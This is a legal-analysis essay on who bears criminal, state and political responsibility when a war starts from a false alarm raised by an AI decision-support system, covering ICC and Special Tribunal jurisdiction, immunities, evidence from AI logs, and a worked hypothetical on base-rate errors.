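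If such tools improve judgment, they will also change what people expect of leaders. A president who refused to consult a system with a good record of detecting false alarms might deserve more blame than one who had no such system. Vold's proposal keeps the decision, and so the responsibility, with the commander, but this works only if the commander has enough time and knowledge to disagree with the ranking.

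### Four kinds of responsibility at once

Legally, holding an engineer responsible does not make the minister less responsible, although much of the argument about dividing responsibility is based on the assumption that there is a fixed amount to share. Moral blame, political accountability, state responsibility and criminal guilt have different tests and consequences, and all four can follow from the same war.

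Under Article 25(4) of the Rome Statute, an individual's criminal responsibility does not affect the state's responsibility. Likewise, under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state's responsibility leaves open that of the people who acted for it. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice called this "duality of responsibility" a constant feature of international law. It held that a state could be responsible for genocide even if no court had convicted an individual. The same reasoning would apply to a war started on a false alarm.

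More than one state may also be responsible. The commission's articles make a state responsible for knowingly helping another to commit a wrongful act. This may apply to a government that gives an ally a forecast it knows to be false, if the ally goes to war because of it. Where several states are responsible for the same act, the victim can claim against each, but it cannot recover more than its total loss.

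Criminal guilt is personal, and having more defendants does not reduce it. If a president and a defence minister both knew that the supposed bombers were airliners, each is guilty of the whole crime. ICC judges consider each person's degree of participation at sentencing.

Political accountability does not require fault. Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, resigned in April 1982 after Argentina surprised the government by invading the Falkland Islands. A committee under Lord Franks later concluded that the government was not to blame for Argentina's decision to invade. A minister whose early-warning system failed could likewise resign without admitting to carelessness, let alone a crime.

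The four kinds of responsibility had different outcomes over Iraq, and any one outcome alone would give a misleading picture of who was responsible. Chilcot criticised many people, which is the nearest thing to an official judgment of moral blame. Blair had won another election in 2005, and no court has ever ruled on whether the invasion was lawful. In 2017 the High Court in London refused to let a former Iraqi general bring a private prosecution against Blair, Goldsmith and the wartime foreign secretary, Jack Straw, because aggression is not a crime in English law.

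An inquiry can criticise people on evidence that would not convict them, so it owes them some protection. British inquiries usually warn those they intend to criticise and allow them to reply, a practice that helped to delay Chilcot's report. The chance to reply matters more to an analyst than to a former prime minister, who has lawyers and can publish a defence. The analyst may have no other opportunity to explain, for example, that the procedure allowed only twenty seconds to approve a forecast.

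## Finding a court and proving the case

A government can set up an inquiry into a war whenever it chooses, but a prosecutor needs a court with jurisdiction over both the crime and the accused, and for aggression there is often no such court. AI does not affect this problem, because jurisdiction depends on which states fought and which treaties they had joined. It does affect proof, because to show what a leader knew, a prosecutor may have to rely on computer logs that the leader's own ministry controls and keeps secret.

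### Which wars the ICC can judge

Article 15 bis of the Rome Statute covers aggression cases that a member state refers to the ICC or that the prosecutor opens independently. Siegle explains in *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* that the article excludes acts by nationals of non-member states and acts on those states' territory. The court's other crimes have no such exclusion. In 2023 ICC judges issued a warrant for President Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. They could do so even though Russia is not a member, because the alleged crimes took place in Ukraine, which had accepted the court's authority. They could not have issued a warrant for the invasion itself, even with Ukraine's consent. The human rights group ECCHR is campaigning to change this rule (*Prevent Aggression*).

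According to *The Nuremberg Academy contextualises the ICC ASP special session* (Gavira Díaz and Petrossian, 2025), both the attacking and the attacked state must have ratified the Kampala amendments as well as being members of the court. By July 2025, 49 states had ratified them, well under half of the members. Britain and France had not. A member can also opt out by lodging a declaration with the court. If the Security Council has not found that an act of aggression took place, the prosecutor must wait six months and then ask the pre-trial judges for permission to investigate.

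The membership limits do not apply if the Security Council refers the situation to the court, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a referral. ICLRS's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2025) gives Russia's permanent seat as one reason why the Council never referred the invasion of Ukraine. The same obstacles apply to the 2026 war between the United States, Israel and Iran, because none of the three is a member of the court and the United States could veto a referral. Even conclusive proof that a leader in that war knew a forecast was false would not bring an aggression charge before the ICC.

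Member states discussed these limits at a special session in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu had proposed giving the court the same jurisdiction over aggression as over its other crimes. The court could then try a non-member's leaders for attacking a member. It still could not try leaders for a war between two non-members unless one of them accepted its jurisdiction, and the change would almost certainly not cover wars that had already begun. The states did not adopt the proposal, but agreed by consensus to review progress at a meeting in 2027 and to consider an amendment at another special session in 2029. Gavira Díaz and Petrossian report that Christoph Safferling, the director of the Nuremberg Academy, called himself "cautiously optimistic" about this outcome.

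### The tribunal for Ukraine

On 25 June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the European Union, agreed on another way to try Russia's leaders, the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine. The tribunal's Statute, published by the Council of Europe, uses the same definition of the crime as Article 8 bis, including the leadership requirement. The tribunal can try only aggression against Ukraine, so it could not hear a case about a false alarm elsewhere. Its judgments would still matter to such a case, because they would probably be the first since the 1940s to decide who counts as a state's leader and when a violation of the ban on force is manifest.

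By late 2026 the tribunal had no judges, no prosecutor and no rules of evidence. In May 2026 the Council of Europe's ministers approved the agreement on its Management Committee, which will finance and administer it. Anderson's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (2026) reports that 36 states and the European Union took part. At least 16 must complete their domestic procedures before work can start. h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026) reports that Ukraine became the tenth on 25 November, when 293 members of its parliament voted to join. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, wants the tribunal to open in 2027. Укрінформ's *Спецтрибунал щодо агресії РФ може розпочати роботу наприкінці 2027 року* (2026) reports that Mark Ellis, head of the International Bar Association, thinks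 a "skeleton" tribunal could realistically open in The Hague at the end of 2027 or in early 2028. The committee would choose the judges and prosecutor during that phase.

The Statute omits two things that would matter to a leader who relied on AI. First, it holds leaders responsible if they planned, instigated, ordered, committed or attempted aggression, but it does not mention command responsibility. A prosecutor could not easily charge a president with failing to restrain a general who exploited a false alarm. Second, the chapter on jurisdiction and applicable law contains no general rule on the mental element, so the judges would have to look to treaties and customary law and, failing those, to Ukrainian criminal law.

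The tribunal's judges may well adopt the ICC's requirement of knowledge, but the Bemba decision would not bind them, and a prosecutor could argue that recklessness is enough. The defence would have a good answer, because the agreement creating the tribunal attaches "the greatest importance" to the principle that nobody should be guilty of something that was not a crime at the time, and a lower mental standard would come close to breaching it.

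### Leaders who are still in office

Under international law, a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister has personal immunity from prosecution in other countries' courts. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 2002, in a case about Belgium's arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. The immunity covers all their private and official acts and ends when they leave the post. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine and Immunities* (Quénivet, 2026) lists four ways the judges recognised that a leader could still be prosecuted. The leader's own courts can prosecute, the leader's state can waive the immunity, foreign courts can act after the leader has left office, and "certain international criminal courts" may prosecute at any time.

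Officials of every rank also have functional immunity, which covers their official acts even after they leave office. Whether it extends to aggression is disputed. The International Law Commission's latest draft articles add aggression to the crimes to which functional immunity does not apply, but some Commission members have objected that such exceptions do not reflect existing law.

The Special Tribunal's Statute removes functional immunity but leaves personal immunity in place. If the prosecutor charges a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister, the pre-trial judge must suspend the case until the accused leaves office or the accused's state waives the immunity. The prosecutor may still collect evidence and make the charges public, as long as this does not constrain the leader. The tribunal can try people in their absence, but only after a judge has confirmed the indictment,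 so it cannot try a serving president that way either.

Contributors to the American law journal Just Security argued that personal immunity does not bar prosecution before a genuinely international court. Quénivet defends the Statute's more cautious approach, arguing that the tribunal gets its jurisdiction from Ukraine and therefore resembles a foreign national court. Open Society Justice Initiative's *Immunities and a Special Tribunal for Ukraine* (2023) describes the case law as sparse and unsettled, which is a reason for caution because a later court could annul a conviction for lack of jurisdiction.

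The ICC does not recognise immunity for serving leaders, but it has no police. Tajikistan, an ICC member, did not arrest Putin when he visited in October 2025.

Only three offices carry personal immunity under the Statute. Defence ministers, chiefs of staff, national security advisers and former leaders do not have it. A Ukrainian official, Mykola Yurlov, said the tribunal could prosecute Russia's former prime minister Dmitry Medvedev, according to LB.ua's *Радник МЗС з питань Спецтрибуналу Микола Юрлов* (2026).

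A similar tribunal could immediately try the chief of staff who knew that the reported bombers were airliners and concealed it, while the president who gave the order stayed in office. The chief of staff's lawyers would probably say that the president knew everything, and the judges might have to decide whether that was true without hearing from the president. By the time the president left office, the witnesses' memories would have faded, and the ministry might have replaced the warning system and deleted its logs.

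### National courts and claims between states

Immunity under international law does not prevent a country's own courts from trying its leaders, and those courts would have the most direct access to the evidence. In practice, such trials usually require a change of government. The courts of the attacked state can also claim jurisdiction because the attack took place there. In 2019, a Kyiv court tried Viktor Yanukovych, Ukraine's former president, in his absence and convicted him of treason and complicity in Russia's aggressive war.

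Courts in third countries are a weaker option. Some countries, including Britain, have no offence of aggression, and others limit it. German law, for example, covers aggression abroad only if the accused is German or the attack was directed against Germany. The states that adopted the Kampala amendments also recorded their understanding that the amendments give national courts no right or duty to try another state's aggression.

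An attacked state can seek compensation without identifying a guilty leader. Compensation may be the only realistic legal remedy for a war that began with an honest error, but the International Court of Justice needs both states' consent to hear a case. Ukraine's allies are trying to build a substitute. The Council of Europe has set up a register of the damage caused by Russia's invasion, and the Asser Institute (2025) describes the register as a first step towards a compensation mechanism. A claims commission is to follow, but in late November 2026 it still needed 13 more ratifications, according to *До запуска Спецтрибунала по агрессии РФ не хватает 6 ратификаций* (2026). Such a commission can assess Ukraine's losses without Russia's cooperation, but collecting the money is a separate problem.

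### What an AI-assisted decision leaves behind

If a court had jurisdiction over the earlier example of the false report of enemy bombers, evidence could come from the AI system's records and from ordinary sources, such as emails, briefing papers, minutes of meetings and the memories of the people who attended them. A well-run system would keep each prompt (the user's instruction or question), each output and the time it appeared, the model version, the settings in force and the data the model received. It would also record which accounts opened each output.

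Timestamps can show whether an alarm came before or after the order to attack. If someone changed the alert threshold the week before, investigators can trace who did it. The stored data can show whether a sensor failed, an enemy planted false signals or the model misread accurate information. Comparing the model's output with the briefing paper shows whether a warning was left out, and earlier drafts of the paper may show who removed it.

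Records usually become sparser as information gets closer to the leader. An access log proves that someone using a particular account opened a file, but not that they read it. A head of government may never use the system, because aides print information out, summarise it or mention it on the way to a meeting. The best evidence of what the leader learned may therefore still be a handwritten note or a private secretary's testimony.

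A prosecutor may also be unable to reproduce the system's answer. Language models usually generate text partly at random, and those that Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested often gave different advice when given the same prompt again. The supplier may have updated or withdrawn the version in use that night. Even if that version is still available, the radar data and intelligence reports fed into it will have changed, so a rerun would need a copy of the original data to test the same question.

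Rerunning the system can still be useful if the ministry kept the model and the data. If it predicts an attack in 97 runs out of 100, the alarm was typical of the system, and investigators should look at how the ministry tested it. If it predicts an attack in only three, someone may have repeated the question until the system gave the answer they wanted, or a single run may have produced an unlikely result. Investigators should be able to tell which happened from the prompt log.

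The hardest evidence to recover is the reason for an AI system's assessment. An analyst can explain an assessment under cross-examination by saying that the bombers had refuelled and their crews had stopped using the radio. A neural network produces its output through a vast number of small calculations, none of which corresponds to such a reason. Some models can write an explanation, but that explanation is another output and may not describe what produced the first one. A judge who treated it as testimony would give it too much weight.

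How much a court needs to know about the workings of an AI system depends on the legal question. If a state pleads a reasonable mistake, the system's workings and test results are central. In the criminal case, the court needs to know the content of the alarm, whether the leader read it and whether the leader believed it. It can often establish these facts without knowing how the model reached its conclusion.

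### Records that the state will not release

The Nuremberg prosecutors had the German government's captured files. A court trying a leader whose state has not collapsed must ask that state, its allies or its suppliers for evidence. The state can classify all of it, and suppliers can plead trade secrets. Under the Rome Statute, a member state can refuse an ICC request for documents that concern its national security. The judges can press the state to find a compromise, but they cannot search its archives.

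The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had stronger powers because the Security Council created it. In 1997 its appeals judges held that Croatia could not withhold documents merely by invoking national security, though judges could examine sensitive papers in private. The Special Tribunal for Ukraine can give binding orders only to Ukraine. Other members of its Management Committee will cooperate within the limits of their own laws, and Russia will presumably not cooperate.

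Friendly intelligence services can fill some of the gaps in the evidence, but keeping their documents confidential can put a trial at risk. The Council of Europe's Statute allows the prosecutor to accept documents on condition that they stay confidential and are used only to find new evidence. The ICC has a similar rule, which nearly ended its first trial. In 2008 the judges halted the case against Thomas Lubanga because the prosecutor had obtained more than 200 documents on such terms, mostly from the United Nations, and could not show the defence those that might help it. The trial went ahead only after the providers relaxed their conditions.

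The same conflict could easily arise in a case about AI. Suppose an ally intercepted a message from the accused leader that reads, "The system is certain. God help us." The message supports a defence of honest belief, so the prosecutor could not fairly hide it, but the ally might refuse to reveal that it had been listening. The Special Tribunal's Statute makes the prosecutor's general duty to disclose such evidence subject to the Statute's more specific provisions, so the judges may have to decide whether a trial without the message would be fair.

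States suing each other also keep secrets, and the International Court of Justice has been rather tolerant of this. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain refused to produce its orders for the voyage, citing naval secrecy, and the judges drew no conclusion against it. Because evidence about the minefield was in Albania's hands, they also let Britain rely more freely on inference, and found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. A state that has been attacked and cannot obtain the attacker's logs could ask for the same latitude.

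### Judges and technology they cannot inspect

International relations scholar Sarah Logan argues that courts can hold people accountable for decisions involving AI even if nobody can see inside the system. In her view, the demand for explainable AI is a demand for certainty about how a decision was made. People assume that accountability requires certainty, and that certainty requires transparency, because they are used to governments that keep minutes and archives. Truman's presidential library, for instance, has more than 500 documents on the decision to bomb Hiroshima. AI systems produce no comparable record of their own workings.

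Logan replies that international criminal courts have never had that kind of transparency. They cannot observe the past or look into a defendant's mind, and governments often refuse them documents. They reach verdicts on evidence, including evidence from technology that the judges do not understand. Her examples come from the ICTY, whose judges had wide freedom in weighing each piece of evidence.

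The first is the trial of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the murder of thousands of Bosnian Muslim men and boys after the fall of Srebrenica in July 1995. The prosecution presented reports on exhumations, autopsies and laboratory work, including DNA analysis. In their 2001 judgment, the judges valued this evidence because shell casings, traces of explosives and human tissue, and the contents of the graves matched the accounts of men who had survived the executions. Logan calls this corroboration. A similar approach to decisions on force might be to compare an AI system's output with independent sources.

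Logan's second lesson, contestability, comes from the trial of Vujadin Popović and six other officers. The defence called witnesses to attack the DNA matching and the credentials of the experts who had done it. The judges found the matching reliable and wrote that the defence evidence "serves only to strengthen" that conclusion. They could judge which experts answered the criticisms better without being able to do the laboratory work themselves. Logan suggests that governments could create a similar contest before a decision by having rival systems produce arguments for different conclusions.

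The third lesson concerns authenticity. In the case against Zdravko Tolimir, a senior Bosnian Serb intelligence officer, the prosecution relied on American aerial images of disturbed earth at the sites of mass graves. Washington had supplied them on condition that nobody in court discussed how it obtained them. The defence objected that it could not test images of unknown origin. The judges admitted them, treating their official source as evidence of authenticity, so the defence had to show that they were unreliable. By contrast, the tribunal that tried those accused of killing Lebanon's former prime minister Rafic Hariri excluded American cables published by WikiLeaks because it could not verify them.

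Logan takes another distinction from Lindsay Freeman, an expert on digital evidence. Courts tend to treat an unaltered digital item as a document, but if somebody has processed or enhanced it, they tend to treat it as forensic evidence that an expert must explain. This distinction works well for AI, since the stored alarm from 4.10 a.m. is a document and an engineer's later reconstruction of why the system raised it is forensic evidence. The engineer should be available for cross-examination.

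She also borrows Ashley Deeks's idea of explaining a model from the outside. Engineers can testify about what they designed it to do, which data they used and how it performed in tests, without claiming to know why it gave a particular answer. A court could learn from this testimony whether a ministry had good reason to trust the system.

### From mass graves to a leader's mind

Logan shows convincingly that judges do not need to understand a technology to use it. But the comparison with DNA matching is weaker on reliability. A judge may not understand DNA matching, but scientists do, and a second laboratory can test the same bone. Even the people who built a model may not understand how it forecasts a war, and there have been too few wars to check its forecasts against. Anyone who used such a forecast to prove that an attack was coming would be asking the court to take more on trust than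 it does with DNA evidence.

The images in the Tolimir case were also unusually easy to check, because investigators could dig where they showed disturbed earth and find bodies. The United States, which supplied the images, had political interests in Bosnia but was not on trial. In an aggression case, the logs may come from a successor government that wants a conviction or an attacked state that hacked the ministry's network. Neither could vouch for the logs as the judges let the United States vouch for its images. Logs are also easy to alter, so the court would need proof of who had held the files since the night of the attack.

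Authenticity and contestability can also conflict, because the defence has less room to challenge evidence when the court trusts its source. Logan recognises that Washington's conditions limited the debate and warns that companies could do the same by claiming trade secrets. If the main evidence is a secret system's log, judges should insist that at least a security-cleared defence expert can examine it.

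The more basic difficulty is that the graves, the DNA and the images proved what had happened on the ground. In an aggression case, the equivalent fact is that no bombers took off, which the neighbour's flight records or a third country's radar could prove without evidence from the AI system. It is harder to establish whether the leader knew that no bombers had taken off.

The appeal in the Krstić case shows the limits of physical evidence. The trial judges convicted him of genocide in 2001 after finding that he shared the intent to destroy the Bosnian Muslims of Srebrenica. According to Logan, the state of the graves helped them reach that finding. In 2004 the appeals judges largely upheld the findings about the killings but held that the evidence did not prove Krstić's own genocidal intent. They replaced his conviction with one for aiding and abetting genocide, because he had known what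 others intended and had let them use his troops and resources.

The appeal is encouraging for a prosecutor in an aggression case, who has to prove knowledge of the facts but not a desire to destroy anyone. But much of the evidence of Krstić's knowledge concerned his meetings and conversations, not forensic science. In one intercepted call, another officer asked him for men to help with 3,500 "parcels", a code word for prisoners. The useful evidence in an AI case would be similar. A message telling the leader that the aircraft were airliners, and the leader's reply, would be more useful than a complete technical account of the model.

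Other evidence can link such messages to a leader's state of mind. Suppose the log shows that the leader's account opened a correction at 4.10, and the order to attack went out at 4.20. The defence will say that the leader never read the correction, or read it and still trusted the original alarm. Those explanations become hard to believe if a private secretary testifies that the leader read the correction aloud, and the leader then called the air force and told it not to check. Without the secretary's testimony and the call, the judges would probably have to acquit, because a court can infer guilt only if no other reasonable conclusion is open.

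Evidence is hardest to contest when the accused is absent, as most defendants before the Special Tribunal may be. Assigned lawyers can challenge a log's authenticity, but they cannot say what their client believed in the few minutes before the decision. The Statute gives a person convicted in their absence the right to a new trial in their presence, but the second court would have to reconstruct those minutes years later.

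Missing records have different effects in criminal cases and claims between states. The Special Tribunal's Statute, like the Rome Statute, forbids shifting the burden of proof to the accused, so a prosecutor who finds empty log files cannot simply ask the judges to assume that the missing records were incriminating. Proof that the leader had ordered the deletion would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, and intentionally destroying evidence is itself an offence. But if the ministry's software erased its logs every 30 days, the gap would favour the leader. An attacked state suing for compensation could cite the same gap and ask the judges for the help that Britain received against Albania.

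## A worked case

In this invented case, State A and State B have disputed their shared border for years. A's defence ministry has bought a decision-support system that examines satellite images, radio traffic and rail movements every week and raises an alarm if they suggest that B is preparing to attack. In tests on past cases, the system caught 90 per cent of real preparations and raised a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks. A senior official connected it to the intelligence feeds and designed the one-page form used to report its alarms to ministers. The system has been in service for six weeks without raising an alarm.

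At 2 a.m., the system reports that B will attack at dawn. The defence minister takes the form to the president, who asks how good the system is. "Ninety per cent accurate," the minister answers, repeating a phrase the official had copied from the supplier's brochure. The president orders strikes, and by 4 a.m. A's aircraft have bombed three of B's bases and killed 400 people. B had not planned an attack, and its soldiers were loading lorries for an exercise. Everyone in A who handled the alarm believed it. Both states are members of the ICC, have ratified the Kampala amendments and have not opted out, so the court has jurisdiction.

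Governments are interested in systems like this one. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, attributes the interest partly to reports that commercial AI predicted the events leading up to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. These reports cover only successes. A system that raised an alarm every week would have predicted the invasion too, so a buyer also needs to know how often the alarms are false.

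### How often an alarm is right

How likely an alarm is to be right depends on both the test results and how often B really prepares to attack, which statisticians call the prior probability or base rate. Suppose B does so in 1 per cent of weeks, and imagine 10,000 weeks.

B is preparing an attack in 100 of those weeks, and the system raises an alarm in 90 per cent of them, which gives 90 true alarms. It also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the other 9,900 weeks, which gives 495 false alarms. The ministry therefore receives 585 alarms, of which about 15 per cent are true.

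Now suppose that relations are worse and B prepares an attack in 10 per cent of weeks. The same system raises 900 true alarms in 1,000 dangerous weeks and 450 false ones in 9,000 quiet weeks. So 900 of its 1,350 alarms, or about 67 per cent, are correct.

The alarm is still useful evidence. It is 18 times as likely in a dangerous week as in a quiet one (90 per cent against 5), so it multiplies the odds of an attack by 18. If the odds start at 1 to 99, they become 18 to 99, or 2 to 11, which is a chance of about one in seven. That is a good reason to wake the president and telephone B, but a poor reason to bomb anyone.

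"Ninety per cent accurate" describes how often the system detects a real attack in preparation, but the president needed to know how often an alarm means that an attack is coming. "Accurate" could also mean the share of all weeks in which the system is right, which is about 95 per cent if attacks are rare. A system that never raised an alarm would do better by that measure, at 99 per cent.

Doctors make the same mistake when they interpret medical tests. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, cite a German example in which a positive result on one Covid test was right 2 per cent of the time when infection was rare and 81.6 per cent when one person in ten was infected. They gave eight problems of this kind to 30 physicians and 56 students. On each problem, between 65 and 93 per cent of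 the answers were wrong, and the physicians did not score significantly better than the students. The sample was small, but a president has probably had less practice with such problems than a doctor.

### Choosing the base rate

Somebody has to decide whether the base rate for the week in question is 1 per cent or 10 per cent. In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) argues that the rate for all pairs of countries is almost useless, because most pairs have nothing to fight about, and that analysts should ask how often similar crises escalate. About 19 per cent of the crises since 1945 that began with a non-violent military move, such as a mobilisation, escalated to serious clashes or full-scale war. If A's officials used 19 per cent as their base rate, an alarm would be right about 81 per cent of the time.

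That would probably be too high. The 19 per cent covers escalation by either side at any point in a crisis, which may last for months, whereas A wants to know whether B is preparing to attack this week. It also applies only if A and B are already in a crisis, and a long border quarrel may not qualify.

A's analysts could also count the same evidence twice. One of them might raise the base rate from 1 to 10 per cent because B's soldiers are loading lorries. If the lorries also triggered the alarm, the 67 per cent figure counts them in both the base rate and the update. A second alarm based on the same images would have the same weakness. With the 1 per cent base rate, a second alarm from an independent source as reliable as the system would raise the odds from 2:11 to 36:11, a chance of about 77 per cent.

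### Which number reached the president

On the night of the strikes, A's officials had all the figures they needed to estimate the chance of an attack, but nobody had the job of combining them. The ministry's engineers knew the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and an analyst in the intelligence service had estimated the base rate at 1 per cent. The official's form had room for one figure, and the president took it to mean there was a 90 per cent chance of attack.

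This matters because the law treats a state's knowledge differently from a person's. A court deciding whether A was careful can consider everything A's officials could reasonably have put together, including the 15 per cent, which they could have worked out in a minute. But when it judges the president, it must ask what the president actually knew.

Repeating a figure can also make people more certain than they should be. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, and the officials were particularly likely to believe false statements. Most of the questions were quick ones about current facts, such as defence spending, so the results describe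 officials' intuitions rather than careful advice on war. They are still relevant to a president woken at 2 a.m., who is also relying on intuition.

The wording of a briefing can make the calculation easier. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 medical students. Before any training, 36 per cent solved a problem stated in percentages, and 68 per cent solved one stated as counts of people. The two problems were different, so one may have been easier regardless of format, but many earlier studies also found that people do better with counts. A form stating that 11 of every 13 such alarms are false would have been hard for the president to misunderstand.

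### State A

A is responsible and owes B reparation on either view of mistaken self-defence. If the UN Charter requires a real attack, A's claim fails because there was none. If an honest and reasonable mistake is enough, the claim still fails because A's mistake was honest but unreasonable. A careful state would not have treated a detection rate as the chance of an attack, and would have used the hours before dawn to check. Even a properly calculated 67 per cent chance of an attack would have left one chance in three of bombing a neighbour that had done nothing.

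The strikes are on the list of acts of aggression, but it is less certain that they were a manifest violation. The ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010) records the understanding that neither character, gravity nor scale is enough alone. Four hundred deaths are grave, and strikes on three bases in one night are moderate in scale. A's best argument is that the strikes had the character of bungled self-defence, though its carelessness weakens this argument. If the court found that the violation was not manifest, none of the individuals could be guilty of aggression. The rest of the analysis assumes that it was manifest.

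### The president and the defence minister

The president easily meets the leadership requirement and initiated the attack by ordering it. Hajdin treats the violence as a consequence of the leader's conduct, and its being an act of aggression as a circumstance. The president meant to cause the violence but believed that B would attack at dawn, and so did not know the circumstance that made the strikes unlawful. That mistake of fact should lead to an acquittal, even though the president would have discovered it by asking one more question.

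The prosecutor's best reply is that the president knew there was time to check before dawn, and so knew the facts that made the strikes unnecessary. That reply would be stronger if the system had predicted an attack two weeks away. Command responsibility does not help the prosecutor, because no subordinate committed aggression.

The defence minister, who shares control of the armed forces with the president, probably also counts as a leader. The minister knew both test results but did not see what they implied, and believed the alarm. Repeating the brochure's phrase was careless, but the crime requires knowledge, so the minister should be acquitted too.

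The minister could not rely simply on having obeyed the president. Article 33 of the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* excuses obedience only if the person was legally bound to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The minister would struggle to meet the last condition, because the court would already have found a manifest violation of the Charter. The minister's defence is instead the mistake of fact.

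### The official and the supplier's chief executive

The official chose the misleading phrase and left out the false-alarm rate, so an inquiry might reasonably blame the official more than the president. But the official does not control or direct A's political or military action, so the ICC could not convict the official of aggression even if the omission had been deliberate. The official is more likely to face disciplinary proceedings.

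The supplier's chief executive also does not meet the leadership requirement. Lawyers such as Loizides would not exempt private accomplices on that basis, but an accomplice must still have the necessary knowledge, and the chief executive knew nothing of the strikes. A war crimes charge would also be difficult, because B's bases were military targets. A claim against the company over its brochure is more realistic.

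These results are provisional because no court has tried such a case, and Weisbord writes that judges will have to "chart a new course" on the mental element and the defences.

| Who | Provisional result | Rule that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Responsible, and owes reparation | The UN Charter's ban on force; an unreasonable mistake is no excuse |
| President | Probably acquitted | Mistake of fact (Rome Statute, Article 32) |
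| Defence minister | Probably acquitted | Mistake of fact (Rome Statute, Article 32) |
| Official who integrated the system | Not guilty of aggression at the ICC | Leadership requirement (Rome Statute, Article 25(3 bis)) |
| Supplier's chief executive | Not guilty of aggression at the ICC | Leadership requirement (Rome Statute, Article 25(3 bis)) |

### If the president had seen the 15 per cent figure

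Suppose that at 3 a.m. an analyst told the president in a memo that only about 15 per cent of such alarms are right. The president read it, initialled it and ordered the strikes anyway.

The president now knew that the alarm was probably false, but under the ICC's present approach that is still only recklessness, because a 15 per cent chance of attack left the president well short of virtual certainty that no attack was coming. If the strikes were unlawful because B was not about to attack, the president did not know the fact that made them unlawful and should still be acquitted.

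The result may change if the legality of the strikes depends on the evidence A had at the time, as it does in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. The strikes would then be unlawful because the evidence was weak and there was time to check it. The president knew both facts, and was wrong only in thinking that the law allowed a state to bomb on a chance of about one in seven. That is a mistake of law, which would not normally be a defence. This approach is more lenient to states, but it could be harsher on a president who had read the memo.

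The defence would object that this treats recklessness as knowledge, and a court might agree. The president could also say that the 15 per cent figure was based on an ordinary week and that this week seemed much more dangerous. That would be a reasonable answer if the president had said so at the time or had seen the 10 per cent estimate.

The exact content of the memo would matter at trial. If it listed a detection rate of 90 per cent, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a base rate of 1 per cent, it gave enough information to calculate the 15 per cent. But most of the physicians in the study by Hefter and colleagues could not do that kind of calculation, so the prosecutor could not safely assume that the president did it in the middle of the night.

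The memo would remove any remaining argument that A's mistake was reasonable. It would not change the result for the official or the chief executive, and it would affect the minister only if the minister had read it.

### If the minister had lowered the alarm threshold

Suppose instead that the minister wanted a war with B and, a month earlier, had told the official to make the system more sensitive so that it would provide a justification. It now catches 97 per cent of real preparations but raises a false alarm in 40 per cent of quiet weeks. If real preparations occur in 1 per cent of weeks, 10,000 weeks produce 97 true alarms and 3,960 false ones, so about 2.4 per cent of alarms are correct. If false alarms are independent from week to week, the chance of at least one in four quiet weeks is 87 per cent. The minister can wait for an alarm and then truthfully tell the president that the system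 catches more attack preparations than it did before.

Lowering a warning threshold can be legitimate. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats warning as a trade-off between false positives and false negatives, in which the right balance depends on the consequences of each. The minister's offence is arranging an alarm to justify a particular attack and hiding from the president that the alarm was worthless.

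The minister is now the person most likely to be convicted. Adjusting the system to justify an attack on B counts as preparation, and the minister committed the crime through the deceived president. The alarm had a 2.4 per cent chance of being right and there was no other evidence of an attack, so the minister was close enough to certain that it was false to have the knowledge that the crime requires. The main defence would be that the minister sincerely believed, from other intelligence, that B was about to attack. In that case the minister deceived the president but may not have had that knowledge.

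The president's legal position improves, unless there were signs of what the minister was doing, in which case command responsibility could apply. The official who changed the setting is still not a leader, even if they knew why the minister wanted the change. State A can no longer claim an honest mistake, because one of its ministers arranged the error, and a court would find it much easier to call the violation manifest.

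If the president had telephoned B and cancelled the strikes, there would have been no act of aggression. The Rome Statute also punishes attempts, but only if the person has begun to carry out the crime by taking a "substantial step". Lawyers could argue about whether adjusting a threshold is enough.

### If the system had fired by itself

In the last variation, the original system has authority to launch missiles at B's bases whenever it raises an alarm. The president approved this six weeks earlier, and on the night of the false alarm nobody is asked to approve the launch.

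A would be responsible on the strict view. A might argue that no one intended to use force against B that night, and most commentators think the ban applies only to intended force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force*, examines state practice and rejects that view, arguing that responsibility depends on whether the state's operation caused the forcible effects, not on intention or negligence. A also fails the reasonableness test, because no careful state would let a system with this false-alarm rate fire by itself.

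The president's position could be worse than in the original case. A leader facing one alarm cannot be certain that it is false, but over years of operation a false alarm becomes almost certain. If the system raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet weeks, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one is 93 per cent within a year and over 99 per cent within two. A president who understood this and left the system authorised to fire for years knew that it would almost certainly bomb B without cause. That meets the ICC's test for a consequence that "will occur in the ordinary course of events", even though the president could not have known the date.

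The president could answer that false alarms tend to cluster, that the engineers had promised to reduce them, or that the authority was due to expire in two months. The prosecutor would also have to show that approving the system counted as preparing a particular use of force. The missiles were aimed at B's bases, which helps the prosecutor. If the president had heard only that the system was "90 per cent accurate", the false-alarm rate would not be evidence of what the president knew.

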